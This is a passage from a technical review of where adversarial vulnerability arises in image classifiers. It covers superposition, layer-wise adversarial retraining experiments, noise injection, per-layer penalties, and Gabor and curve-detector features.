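The first term is the feature's true activity, and the sum is interference from the other features. Interference would be zero if all the directions were perpendicular, but 100 directions can't all be perpendicular in a space of 20 dimensions. Even with the directions arranged to overlap as little as possible, the typical overlap $v_i\cdot v_j$ between two of them is about 0.2, positive or negative.

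Ordinary images cause little interference because they activate few features at once. If four other features are active with a strength of 1, their contributions of size 0.2 partly cancel and typically add up to about $0.2\times\sqrt4=0.4$. The network can learn a threshold, say 0.5, below which it sets signals to zero.

An attacker can choose the signs so that nothing cancels. Shifting each of the 99 other features by 0.05, up or down to match the sign of its overlap with feature $j$, adds 0.01 per feature to the reading of feature $j$. The total is $99\times0.05\times0.2=0.99$, about as strong as if feature $j$ were present. Deliberate interference therefore grows in proportion to the number of features involved, rather than with its square root as accidental interference does.

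With this overlap, an attacker limited to a perturbation of a given total length can move the reading of feature $j$ by up to $\sqrt{1+99\times0.2^2}\approx2.2$ times that length. Without overlap, the factor would be 1. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that false activations in one layer can interfere with features in the next, so the error accumulates.

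Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions, makes a network more vulnerable to attack. They used a small network trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When each feature is rarely present, interference between features seldom matters during training, so the network stores more features per dimension. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was present from 10% to 100% of the time, and attacked each with perturbations 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip when the features were arranged in opposite pairs.

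The effect also ran in the opposite direction, because the same kind of network stored fewer features per dimension when it was trained on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much average interference as the robust one. But robust networks were often harder to attack than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter too.

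Evidence from real networks is more indirect because nobody knows the true features of a ResNet18, so they can't be counted. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of learned features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on adversarially trained ResNet18s than on ordinary ones, as we would expect if robust networks had less superposition. However, the activations of robust networks might also be easier to reconstruct because they vary along fewer directions.

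They then counted how many of these learned features were active for 100,000 ImageNet pictures before and after each of two attacks, PGD and the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

| Part of the ResNet18 | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Block group 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Block group 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Block group 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
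| Block group 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

In the last group of layers, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, compared with only 1.1 to 1.4 times as many in earlier groups. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that PGD's repeated steps can exploit interference that has built up through the network. The result also fits Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that attacks produce feature vectors that clean images do not.

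But a high feature count may be a result of the attack rather than how it works. An autoencoder trained on ordinary activations will probably need more features to describe unusual ones, whatever the cause. FGSM disturbs the first convolution more than PGD does but adds only 2% to the count in the last group. If FGSM fools the network on most of these pictures, a large increase in late features can't be necessary for an attack to succeed. Limiting the count to pictures on which each attack fooled the network would help to settle this.

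### Overlap between the classes

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studied interference at the final read-out, where the features are easy to identify. Each class $c$ has a weight vector $w_c$, and its logit is $w_c\cdot h$. If the vectors overlap, raising one class's logit also changes the others.

They began with small linear networks that compress the evidence for $k$ classes into $m$ dimensions. If $W_e$ is the matrix that does the compressing, the best perturbation for changing class $j$ into class $k$ is proportional to

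$$W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to this formula, where 1 is a perfect match. A high similarity is expected because PGD follows the gradient, and the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two logits. A better test was to give the layer as many dimensions as there were classes. The networks then learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Changing the answer required changing the evidence so much that the correct answer changed too.

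Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the read-out. For each successful attack, they estimated how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class's logit, and compared this with the overlaps between the class vectors. They left out the original and target classes because including them would have inflated the result. In one example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised that for "ship", as expected from the overlaps.

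The average correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions for ten classes and 0.16 with ten dimensions. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The effect also appeared in transformers without a narrow layer, where stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

The high correlations partly follow from the design. If all ten logits depend on only two numbers, an attack can hardly change one logit without changing the others in a fixed pattern. The correlations show how a change in the last layer spreads over the classes, but not why changing pixels by a few grey levels can change that layer so much.

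The low correlations are a bigger problem for the idea that superposition at the read-out explains adversarial vulnerability in general. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have far more than ten dimensions before the read-out, yet attacks at 8/255 still reduce their accuracy to almost zero. On ImageNet, by contrast, some overlap is unavoidable because a ResNet-18 reads 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and they leave its role in inner layers mostly to future work.

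### Networks with more robust deep layers

The fragility of late layers seems to depend on how the network is trained, not on depth alone. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (Ren, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes networks whose deeper layers are more robust than their earlier ones.

Ordinary training adjusts all the layers together to reduce the error at the output. Ren and colleagues train one layer at a time, freeze it and move on to the next. Each layer has its own loss:

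$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B}-\alpha\right|+\beta\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}$$

Here $d_F$ measures the distances between images of different classes, $d_B$ measures those between images of the same class, and $\alpha$ is a target slightly above 1. The second term is the usual classification loss, calculated through a fixed random read-out and weighted by $\beta$. The aim is to keep images of the same class fairly close together and images of different classes further apart at every depth.

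The experiments used networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units each, tested on handwritten digits and grayscale CIFAR-10 images. As the attack grew stronger, accuracy fell more slowly for the deeper layers than for the first, and the same was true for random noise. A network of the same kind with ordinary training was not robust.

So late layers in these networks can reduce the effect of a perturbation instead of increasing it. This is consistent with the loss, which pulls images of one class together and should therefore also pull an attacked image towards its clean version if the attack hasn't moved it too far.

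The evidence comes only from small, fully connected networks, and FGSM is the only attack tested. The networks use tanh activations, which flatten out for large inputs, and the tiny gradients there can cause gradient masking. PGD attacks on each layer's read-out would show whether the deeper layers are actually more robust, and the result would need repeating in convolutional networks.

### An explanation that ignores the layers

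Salvatore and colleagues explain adversarial examples without looking inside the network. They define a class's perceptual manifold as all the images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, each manifold extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. By the same measure, the natural images of a class extend in only about 10. If the "cat" manifold extends in almost every direction, any picture of a dog is likely to be close to part of it.

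In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random image to the region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the region's number of dimensions rose from very low to the maximum. Among 18 real networks, the more robust ones tended to have regions with fewer dimensions, though even the most robust network's regions had about 250.

The number of dimensions isn't strictly related to robustness. In one network with a robust accuracy of 43%, the manifolds had between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions, depending on the class, so a network can gain considerable robustness while some of its manifolds still extend in almost every direction. Salvatore and colleagues compared existing networks and didn't change the dimensions directly, so the number of dimensions may be a consequence of robustness rather than its cause. The manifolds also can't show which layer the weakness arises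 in, because they depend only on the network's final outputs.

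## Retraining only the early or only the late layers

Two studies, from 2021 and 2022, adversarially trained some layers of a network while freezing the rest, and both concluded that the early layers matter most. Their results largely support this for small images. But one study also produced a fairly robust network whose first five convolutional layers had only ordinary training, so early layers don't always need adversarial training.

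### Retraining blocks of VGGs and ResNets

Siddiqui and Breuel split two VGGs and two ResNets into six blocks each, at the points where the network shrinks its activation maps. They first trained each whole network on either clean or attacked images. Then they chose a cut-off, reset the weights on one side of it to random values, and retrained that side while the other stayed frozen. If a network had first been trained on clean images, they retrained it on attacked ones, and vice versa. The CIFAR-10 training attack used seven steps of PGD at 8/255, and the test attack used 200 steps.

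On CIFAR-10, adversarially retraining the early blocks of an ordinary network made it robust, while retraining only the late blocks did not. Retraining just the first two blocks of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but barely affected its clean accuracy. When Siddiqui and Breuel extended adversarial retraining through a ResNet-18 one layer at a time, the first layer brought the largest gain, and the gains levelled off after the seventh. They also tried every combination of blocks, and median robust accuracy fell whenever the early blocks lacked adversarial training.

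Later blocks mattered more when the images were larger. This was noticeable on Imagenette. On the full ImageNet, where Siddiqui and Breuel tested only a ResNet-50, the middle blocks also played a dominant role, but a network whose first two blocks kept their ordinary training still had poor robustness. They suggest that the early blocks alone are too small for ImageNet, since most of the parameters are in the later ones.

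The location of the parameters can't be the whole explanation, because the ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 had the same layers. ImageNet's thousand classes may need more capacity. Image size also changes what an early block does. The first filters in these ResNets are seven pixels wide, which is 22% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image and 3% of the width of a typical ImageNet input. By the last stage, the feature map has shrunk to a single position for CIFAR-10 but is still 7 × 7 for ImageNet. An early block on CIFAR-10 may therefore do work that a middle block does on ImageNet.

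### The order of training matters

Bakiskan and colleagues built similar hybrids, trying each layer as the cut-off between early and late, and gave each hybrid a four-character code. The first two characters describe the early layers and the last two describe the late layers. "A" means adversarial training and "N" means natural (ordinary) training. "1" marks the part they trained first and then froze, and "2" marks the part they reset and retrained. For A1N2, for example, they trained the whole network adversarially, froze the early layers, and retrained the late ones on clean images.

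Their CIFAR-10 ResNet has 17 convolutions, not counting those in its shortcuts: one at the start, then four stages of four. Fully adversarial training gave it a robust accuracy of 48.38% against 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, and ordinary training gave 0%. The hybrids had these robust accuracies:

| Cut-off after | N1A2: ordinary early layers frozen, late layers retrained on attacked images | A2N1: ordinary late layers frozen, early layers retrained on attacked images | A1N2: robust early layers frozen, late layers retrained on clean images | N2A1: robust late layers frozen, early layers retrained on clean images |
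|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 (5 convolutions) | 43.10% | 13.58% | 1.43% | 0.21% |
| Stage 2 (9) | 17.45% | 29.83% | 12.47% | 0.00% |
| Stage 3 (13) | guesses at random | 45.81% | 29.34% | 0.05% |
| Stage 4 (17) | guesses at random | 49.08% | 45.05% | 0.00% |

Resetting and retraining did little harm by themselves. When both rounds of training were adversarial, robust accuracy at these cut-offs stayed between 45% and 49%.

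The last column is the best evidence that early layers are important. Retraining the first five convolutions on clean images raised clean accuracy from 84.01% to 89.39% but destroyed the network's robustness, even though every later layer kept its adversarially trained weights. By contrast, the A1N2 network whose whole fourth stage had ordinary training still had a robust accuracy of 29.34%. With the standard channel widths, that stage contains about three quarters of the network's weights.

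The first column complicates this. After stage 1, N1A2 and N2A1 both combine ordinary early layers with adversarially trained late ones, yet their robust accuracies are 43.10% and 0.21%. In N1A2, the late layers train against attacks that pass through the frozen early layers, so they can learn to handle those layers' output. In N2A1, the late layers trained with different early layers and can't adapt when those are replaced. Keeping the first five convolutions ordinary therefore lowers robust accuracy by about five percentage points, provided that the later layers train with them in place.

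That is hard to reconcile with Siddiqui and Breuel's conclusion that retraining the early layers is both necessary and sufficient for robustness. In the ResNet that Bakiskan and colleagues used, adversarial training of the first five convolutions was not necessary, and with ordinary late layers it was far from sufficient. They report the 43.10% result in their appendix and say little about it. They left N1A2 out of their plots because training failed at the deeper cut-offs.

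Differences in network design may explain part of the disagreement. Siddiqui and Breuel's ResNets shrink a 32 × 32 picture to 8 × 8 before the first residual stage, whereas the ResNet of Bakiskan and colleagues has no pooling step before that stage, so its early layers probably preserve more detail for the late layers to use. The VGG that Bakiskan and colleagues tested tolerated fewer ordinarily trained layers. When two of its 13 convolutions were frozen after ordinary training, adversarial training of the rest gave 33.45%, compared with 42.46% for the fully adversarial network. Training failed when four were frozen.

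When the ResNet is split at its midpoint, retraining the early layers does defend better. Adversarially retraining the first nine convolutions gave 29.83% accuracy under attack, and retraining everything after them gave 17.45%, even though the first nine contain only about 6% of the weights. But retraining the early layers also lowered clean accuracy more, to 51.95%, compared with 72.48% for the later layers.

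The bottom row is relevant to transfer learning, in which developers reuse a trained network's feature layers and train a new read-out. An ordinary linear read-out on top of robust convolutions scored 45.05%, close to the fully adversarial network's score. But the new read-out used the same images and classes, so this doesn't show how much robustness would transfer to a different task.

### Lower loss but the same wrong answers

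When Bakiskan and colleagues adversarially trained only the first quarter or so of the ResNet and gave the rest ordinary training, robust accuracy stayed close to zero, but the loss on attacked images fell. When adversarial training stopped after stage 1, the loss was 19.77, compared with 44.22 for a network split at the same point but given ordinary training on both sides. As adversarial training extended deeper, the loss fell almost exponentially towards that of a network adversarially trained throughout, with the steepest drop in the first few layers. This pattern is one of their main reasons for saying that early layers matter more.

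They prefer loss to accuracy when accuracy is close to zero. With two classes, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 49% and one that gives it 1% are both wrong, but the second is much further from being right.

However, the attacker succeeds in both cases, and loss can fall just because the network becomes less confident. For example, halving every logit would leave all the predictions unchanged but roughly halve the loss on images that the network misclassifies very confidently. The lower loss therefore doesn't prove that the robust early layers removed much of the attack. The single-layer experiments are better evidence because accuracy in them stays well above zero.

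### What late layers cannot undo

The first column of the table also helps to reconcile these results with late divergence. Let $g$ be the frozen early layers and $B(x)$ the set of all pictures within the attacker's budget of picture $x$. If $x$ is a cat and $x'$ is a dog, the later layers can classify both correctly under every attack only if

$$g(B(x)) \cap g(B(x')) = \varnothing$$

That is, the early layers must not produce the same activations for any attacked version of the cat as for any attacked version of the dog. This can fail even if each attacked picture's activations stay close to those of its clean version, as in the toy network with a hundred early units. So the early layers may need retraining even when their activations for clean and attacked pictures are very similar.

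The ResNet results suggest ordinary layers lose the useful differences gradually. After five ordinary convolutions, the later layers could still learn to be robust. After nine, they learned this poorly, and after eleven, the network learned nothing and guessed at random. Bakiskan and colleagues think the perturbation has grown too large by then for the later layers to learn from what they receive.

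The failed runs don't prove that the sets overlap, since a robust solution might exist that training didn't find. Training can also easily settle into random guessing, where giving each of ten classes the same probability produces a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ on any image, attacked or not. In the last ResNet run before the failures, the loss on attacked test images was 2.39, already slightly worse than guessing. Mixing clean images into the training would make guessing a worse solution. Siddiqui and Breuel did this on CIFAR-10, using half clean and half attacked images, but retraining only the late blocks still didn't make their networks robust.

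### Changing one layer

Bakiskan and colleagues also took the fully adversarial ResNet and retrained one layer at a time on clean images. Retraining the first convolution, which has only 1,728 weights, lowered robust accuracy from 48.38% to 14.09%. Retraining the last convolution, which has 2.4 million, lowered it only to 39.17%, so the number of weights can't explain the difference. Clean accuracy stayed between about 85% and 88% whichever convolution was retrained, so retraining didn't simply break the network.

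The other 16 convolutions are grouped into blocks of two, with two blocks per stage. The table gives robust accuracy after retraining each of them alone.

| Stage | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.99%, 13.40% | 21.35%, 24.73% |
| 2 | 15.79%, 18.52% | 26.94%, 31.28% |
| 3 | 24.76%, 23.83% | 30.05%, 34.33% |
| 4 | 32.56%, 34.71% | 37.14%, 39.17% |

Damage decreases with depth but jumps back up at the start of each new stage. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) found a similar pattern in ordinary accuracy. They trained networks on clean images, then reset one layer to its random initial values and tested the network without retraining. They called a layer "critical" if resetting it ruined accuracy and "ambient" if doing so made little difference. The critical layers were near the input in VGGs but spread through the network in ResNets, where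 the early blocks of each stage mattered more.

Shortcuts are a likely reason. In most blocks, the shortcut passes the input on unchanged, so later layers can partly bypass the block. At the start of stages 2 to 4, the shortcut contains a convolution because the feature maps change size. The apparent special link between early layers and robustness may therefore partly be a general feature of how these networks use their layers.

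The finding of Zhang and colleagues also casts doubt on another experiment by Siddiqui and Breuel, who reset single layers of an ordinary ResNet-50 without retraining and found that resetting early layers often raised robust accuracy. Resetting a critical layer could produce a small gain by ruining the classifier, since a network that labels every image "cat" is right for 10% of CIFAR-10 images under any attack.

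When Bakiskan and colleagues adversarially retrained one layer of the ordinary ResNet, robust accuracy never rose above 9.71%, which is no better than guessing, whichever layer they chose. Siddiqui and Breuel likewise found that the gains came from several early layers together. So although an adversarially trained first layer is important to a robust network, adding one to an ordinary network isn't enough.

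### Noise injected at different depths

In adversarial training, the perturbation enters at the pixels. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, added perturbations inside the network instead. If $z_m$ is the output of layer $m$, the next layer receives it with noise $r_m$:

$$z_{m+1} = f(z_m + r_m)$$

They choose the noise to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the noise equals its gradient with respect to $z_m$, which ordinary training already computes, so each pass needs little extra computation. For each batch, they feed in only clean images and repeat the forward and backward passes a few times, updating the noise each time.

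On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 with 13 convolutional layers was most robust with noise injected into only the first four. With noise in a single layer, the network was less robust the deeper that layer was.

Noise added after layer 4 passes through every later layer, so all of them can learn to tolerate it, while noise added near the output reaches only the last few. The experiment therefore fits the N1A2 result, in which late layers learned to handle perturbations from ordinary early layers, just as well as it fits the idea that early layers need to change.

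The update rule also does not scale the noise to the size of the activations at each depth, so the same amount could be large for one layer and negligible for another. Liu and colleagues support their result with a bound in which early noise passes through more weight matrices, but such bounds are very loose.

The comparison of depths used only single-step FGSM, so the depths might rank differently under PGD. Against PGD at 8/255, the finished VGG-16 had a robust accuracy of 28.9%, compared with 41.4% for ordinary PGD adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was higher, at 91.7% compared with 83.1%. Injecting noise early may therefore provide some robustness with little extra computation while preserving clean accuracy.

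### Early layers settle first and late layers overfit

Adversarially trained networks do much better on attacked training images than on attacked test images. The Wide ResNet that Cianfarani and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 classified 98.2% of the attacked training images correctly, but 44.2% of the attacked test images. To find out which layers overfit, they recorded the activations for clean images after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and used CKA to compare them with those after the hundredth and last epoch.

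The outputs of the first two blocks were close to their final state after ten epochs under ordinary training, PGD training and TRADES, while later layers kept changing. After about epoch 30, the loss on attacked validation images rose while the training loss kept falling, which is the usual sign of overfitting. From then on, the later layers moved away from their state at epoch 30, and the early ones barely changed. With a larger perturbation budget of 16/255 in training, the second block also took longer to settle.

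So the early layers could be essential for robustness, while the late layers could cause much of the gap between training and test images. Cianfarani and colleagues suggest freezing the early layers after a few epochs to save computation, and using different regularisation at different depths. But CKA can miss some changes, so an early layer that looks stable might still be changing in ways that matter to an attacker.

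Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in ordinary training in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*. Throughout training, they compared activations for clean pictures with activations for pictures corrupted by natural effects such as noise, blur and altered contrast. In the shallow layers, the two were most similar early on and then drifted apart. This is consistent with the finding that early layers settle quickly, because a layer can keep arranging clean pictures in much the same way while becoming more sensitive to noise.

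Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first freezes the shallow layers early in training. The second resets them to an earlier saved state partway through training and then lets them change only slowly. On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet pictures, freezing raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 42.5%, and the second method raised it to 43.1%. However, freezing lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 2.1 to 2.6 percentage points in four of five combinations with other training techniques.

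Their own tests suggest another explanation for the gains. They froze the shallow layers of a ResNet-18 at different points from epoch 0 to epoch 40, and robustness fell slightly as they froze later. Every setting beat the ordinary network, apparently including epoch 0, when the shallow layers still have random weights. If random filters work at least as well as filters from early training, freezing may help by keeping the shallow layers from learning fragile details, whether or not they have learned robust features first.

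Yang and colleagues' result resembles N2A1, in which training early layers on clean images removed robustness the network already had. But they didn't test adversarial attacks, so their result doesn't show that freezing early layers would protect an ordinary network against PGD. In the N1A2 experiments, networks with frozen ordinary layers could be robust only because their later layers had adversarial training.

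### A training penalty for each layer

Instead of attacking images during training, a developer can add a penalty to the loss that encourages chosen layers to be less sensitive. Lin and colleagues proposed one in 2025. If $F_i$ is the vector of activations at layer $i$, their penalty is

$$\beta_i\left(1-\frac{\langle F_i,\nabla_{F_i}L\rangle}{\|F_i\|\,\|\nabla_{F_i}L\|}\right)$$

where $\beta_i$ sets its strength. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the activations and the gradient of the loss. When it is 1, the loss changes only if the activations grow or shrink as a whole, at least for very small changes. A small perturbation at right angles to the activations then has no effect on the loss. Lin and colleagues consider these sideways perturbations the main danger, because scaling a layer's activations mostly preserves the pattern of features.

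Lin and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Against PGD, accuracy was 73.17% with a penalty on the first layer alone and 74.57% with a penalty on the first three layers, compared with 24.62% for their adversarially trained network. They conclude that the penalty helps most at the first layer and less in deeper layers.

A stronger attack changes the ranking. APGDT, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and targets specific wrong classes, reduced the accuracy of the two penalised networks to 21.53% and 19.35%, while the adversarially trained one kept 28.04%. A fall from about 75% to 19% between two attacks that both follow gradients is a strong sign of gradient masking. The penalty controls the gradient's direction, so it could easily misdirect an attack that follows it.

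Accuracy under APGDT also varied by several points between runs for both penalised networks, so the difference between the two networks is too small to show which layers benefit from the penalty. The alignment transferred poorly to new images. In the first layer, the average cosine was about 0.94 on training images and between 0.47 and 0.54 on test images.

The reported 86.34% accuracy of the undefended network against AutoAttack can't be a correct measure of its robustness. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks that normally includes APGDT, and APGDT alone reduces the same network's accuracy to 0%. AutoAttack was probably misconfigured. Until someone repeats the tests with a working version and an adaptive attack, this penalty is weak evidence about where a defence should go.

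### Confounds in the retraining experiments

The retraining studies used stronger attacks than FGSM, but neither tested its hybrids with a varied set of attacks. Siddiqui and Breuel argue that absolute accuracies don't matter when comparing layers. That holds only if a stronger attack would lower all the hybrids' accuracies by similar amounts. If freezing one part of a network masks gradients more than freezing another, a stronger attack could change the ranking, as it did for the penalised networks.

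The experiments also don't isolate the effect of depth, because moving a cut-off changes the number of trainable layers, the number of weights and the size of the feature maps all at once. Bakiskan and colleagues avoid some of this problem by testing single layers, but they ran each experiment only once, on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet evidence comes from one ResNet-50, which Siddiqui and Breuel trained with single-step attacks at 4/255 and without the clean images they used on the smaller datasets. Their finding that middle blocks matter more on ImageNet could partly reflect these differences in training.

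A fairer test would keep the training and attacks the same and vary only the picture size, for example by shrinking ImageNet photographs to 32, 64 and 128 pixels. If the important layers moved deeper as the pictures grew, their importance would depend on how much of the picture they cover. A defence that works in the first few layers on CIFAR-10 might then have to extend into the middle of a network for full-size photographs.

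## Gabor filters, curve detectors and first layers modelled on the visual cortex

If early layers matter so much for robustness, one option is to design them by hand instead of training them, as several defences do. Adversarial perturbations rarely fool primates, so these defences usually use Gabor filters, which resemble cells in the primate visual cortex. Such front ends help against very small perturbations, but most of the gain disappears at the perturbation sizes normally tested. The best-known design also depends heavily on random noise that it adds to the filters' output.

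### What a Gabor filter computes

A Gabor filter is a patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019), in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, write it as

$$G_\theta(x,y)=e^{-\sigma^2(x'^2+\gamma^2y'^2)}\cos(\lambda x'+\psi)$$

where $x'=x\cos\theta-y\sin\theta$ and $y'=x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta$ are the pixel coordinates after a rotation by the angle $\theta$. The cosine produces the stripes. A larger $\lambda$ packs them more closely, and $\psi$ slides them sideways. The exponential makes them fade, faster for a larger $\sigma$, and $\gamma$ sets how elongated the patch is. Evaluating the formula on a grid of, say, 7 × 7 points gives the filter's weights.

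When $\psi=0$, the filter has a bright stripe through its centre, so it responds to lines. When $\psi=\pi/2$, it is positive on one side of the centre and negative on the other, so it responds to edges.

An attack can move the output of such a filter only so far. If $w$ contains the weights and $\delta$ is a perturbation with budget $\epsilon$, then

$$|w\cdot(x+\delta)-w\cdot x|=|w\cdot\delta|\le\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

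The attacker reaches this limit by adding $\epsilon$ to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting $\epsilon$ from every pixel with a negative weight.

How much that matters for a filter depends on the image patch it is applied to. Suppose the patch matches the filter exactly, with pixels $A$ brighter than mid-grey under the positive weights and $A$ darker under the negative ones. If the weights sum to zero, the mid-grey cancels and the response is $A\sum_i|w_i|$, so the attack can change the response by at most a fraction $\epsilon/A$. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, $A = 0.5$ gives pure black and white stripes, and $A = 0.1$ gives a faint grey texture.

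| Budget | Largest change, amplitude 0.5 | Largest change, amplitude 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| 4/255 | 3.1% | 16% |
| 8/255 | 6.3% | 31% |

For stripes that shade smoothly from light to dark, the percentages are about a quarter higher, because the filter responds less to them than to hard-edged stripes. For both kinds of stripes, strong edges are fairly safe from attack in the first layer, but faint texture is vulnerable. On a blank wall, an attack at 8/255 can produce the same response as real stripes with an amplitude of 0.03. This may partly explain why Siddiqui and Breuel could tell clean from attacked feature vectors even in what was probably background.

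Random noise changes a filter's output much less than an attack does. Suppose a filter covers 7 × 7 pixels in three colours and its 147 weights all have the same size. Shifting each pixel value by $\epsilon$ up or down at random typically moves the output by $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, about a twelfth of what an attacker can achieve.

The limit applies to one filter at one position. Neighbouring positions overlap, and differently oriented filters require different perturbations, so an attacker can't push every first-layer neuron to its limit at once. PGD isn't designed to do this, and later layers may amplify even a small change in the first layer's outputs.

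### How researchers established that some neurons detect curves

Curve detectors are harder to characterise than Gabor filters because no single formula describes them. The best-studied are ten neurons in block 3b of GoogLeNet, the last of the five early layers that Olah and colleagues catalogued. In 2020, researchers tested these neurons in several independent ways.

They began by adjusting the pixels of an image to make a neuron respond as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when they also optimized for variety among the images. These images show only what makes a neuron respond most strongly, so the researchers also looked at ordinary photographs. One neuron, number 379, was active in about 11% of cases. A researcher sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly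 the neuron had responded. The strongest responses were overwhelmingly to curves, while the weak ones were mixed. Weighted by response size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. Some of the rest were probably labelling errors, because a closer look at the "unrelated" patches often revealed a subtle curve.

To measure orientation, the researchers plotted tuning curves, which show how a neuron's response changes as a picture rotates. Each curve had a bell-shaped peak around the neuron's preferred angle, and as one neuron's response faded, another's rose.

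In photographs, curves appear as parts of objects such as clock rims and wheels. The researchers therefore drew their own curves and varied the orientation and the radius separately. Some of these drawings excited the neurons more than almost any photograph did, with responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the neurons responded to a wide range of radii. They responded more weakly to sharp angles, but the response grew as the researchers gradually rounded the corner into an arc.

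Curve detectors form in stages. In the third convolutional layer, curve neurons also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. This weak response persists in block 3a and is gone in 3b. By block 4a, some neurons that look like curve detectors respond instead to particular objects, such as the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle.

The drawings also showed that barely perceptible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could move a neuron's response by several standard deviations. If "several" means three to five, that is between an eighth and a fifth of the strongest response. The researchers found similar fragility in Gabor-like neurons as early as the second layer, and suspected that an attacker free to change every pixel could shift the responses even further.

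Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of how far PGD moves a curve detector. Rathi and Yu's view that early detectors barely react to an attack is plausible for strong edges but remains untested for curves. A simple test would be to record the shift in each of the ten neurons under a standard attack on the final output, an attack aimed at that neuron, and random noise of the same size. Early probes survived the first kind of attack but failed completely under the second, so the two attacks might also affect curve detectors very differently.

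### Curve features spread over several neurons

The ten neurons leave two large gaps in the orientations they cover. Neurons that respond to two different orientations partly fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on GoogLeNet's first five layers and found more curve features in the gaps. No single neuron responds to curves at these angles, so the network must represent them with combinations of neurons.

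Gorton also examined neuron 359 in block 3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, two for single curves and one for the double curve. When Gorton trained the autoencoder with a stronger penalty for using many features, the double-curve feature shrank and the single-curve features grew. This suggests that the double-curve feature was left over from an imperfect split. These are selected examples from what Gorton describes as a very early report, and nobody knows how many of GoogLeNet's neurons split this cleanly.

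Restoring one neuron would restore only part of such a curve feature, which is another reason why patching one neuron at a time can miss an effect in the early layers. Curve detectors are concentrated in one of the parallel branches of block 3b, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight there.

Vision transformers learn curve detectors as well. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports on about 6,600 features that sparse autoencoders extracted from every layer of three transformers and that people then labelled. The second layer of one transformer had curve features, each tuned to a single angle, that together covered the full circle.

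In the first layer of that transformer, one feature detects L-shaped corners only when they fit inside one of the model's square patches, a limitation that convolutional networks don't share. Curve and corner detectors are useful in very different designs, but their usefulness on clean images isn't evidence that an attack can't change their responses.

### First-layer filters after adversarial training

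The filters learned through adversarial training show what a robust first layer can look like. In *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected 71 public robust networks and compared their 3 × 3 filters with those of the same architectures after ordinary training. They described each filter's shape using principal components and measured how much the distribution of shapes differed at each depth. The differences were largest in the deepest layers and in the first layer. Among the early layers, the large difference was limited to the first and disappeared when they included the second layer's filters.

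Ordinary networks had varied first-layer filters, but almost all the robust ones had many filters that took only a weighted sum of the colour values at a single pixel. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that these filters, combined with ReLU, act as a threshold that removes small perturbations.

Suppose a filter subtracts 0.2 from a pixel's brightness, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. A pixel with a brightness of 0.1 then gives zero whether or not an attacker shifts it by 8/255, or about 0.03. A pixel with a brightness of 0.5 gives 0.3, and the attack still shifts that by the full 0.03, so the perturbation grows from 6% of the pixel's value to 10%. A threshold can therefore remove the perturbation from some regions while making it slightly larger, relative to the signal, in others.

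The evidence for this mechanism is mostly visual. In one robust network, the difference between the clean and attacked activations vanished in parts of an example picture, the cat in one map and the background in another. Gavrikov and Keuper didn't remove the filters to see whether the network became less robust. Bakiskan and colleagues found that retraining the first convolution of a robust network on clean images removed most of its robustness, but that would happen whatever the robust filters were doing.

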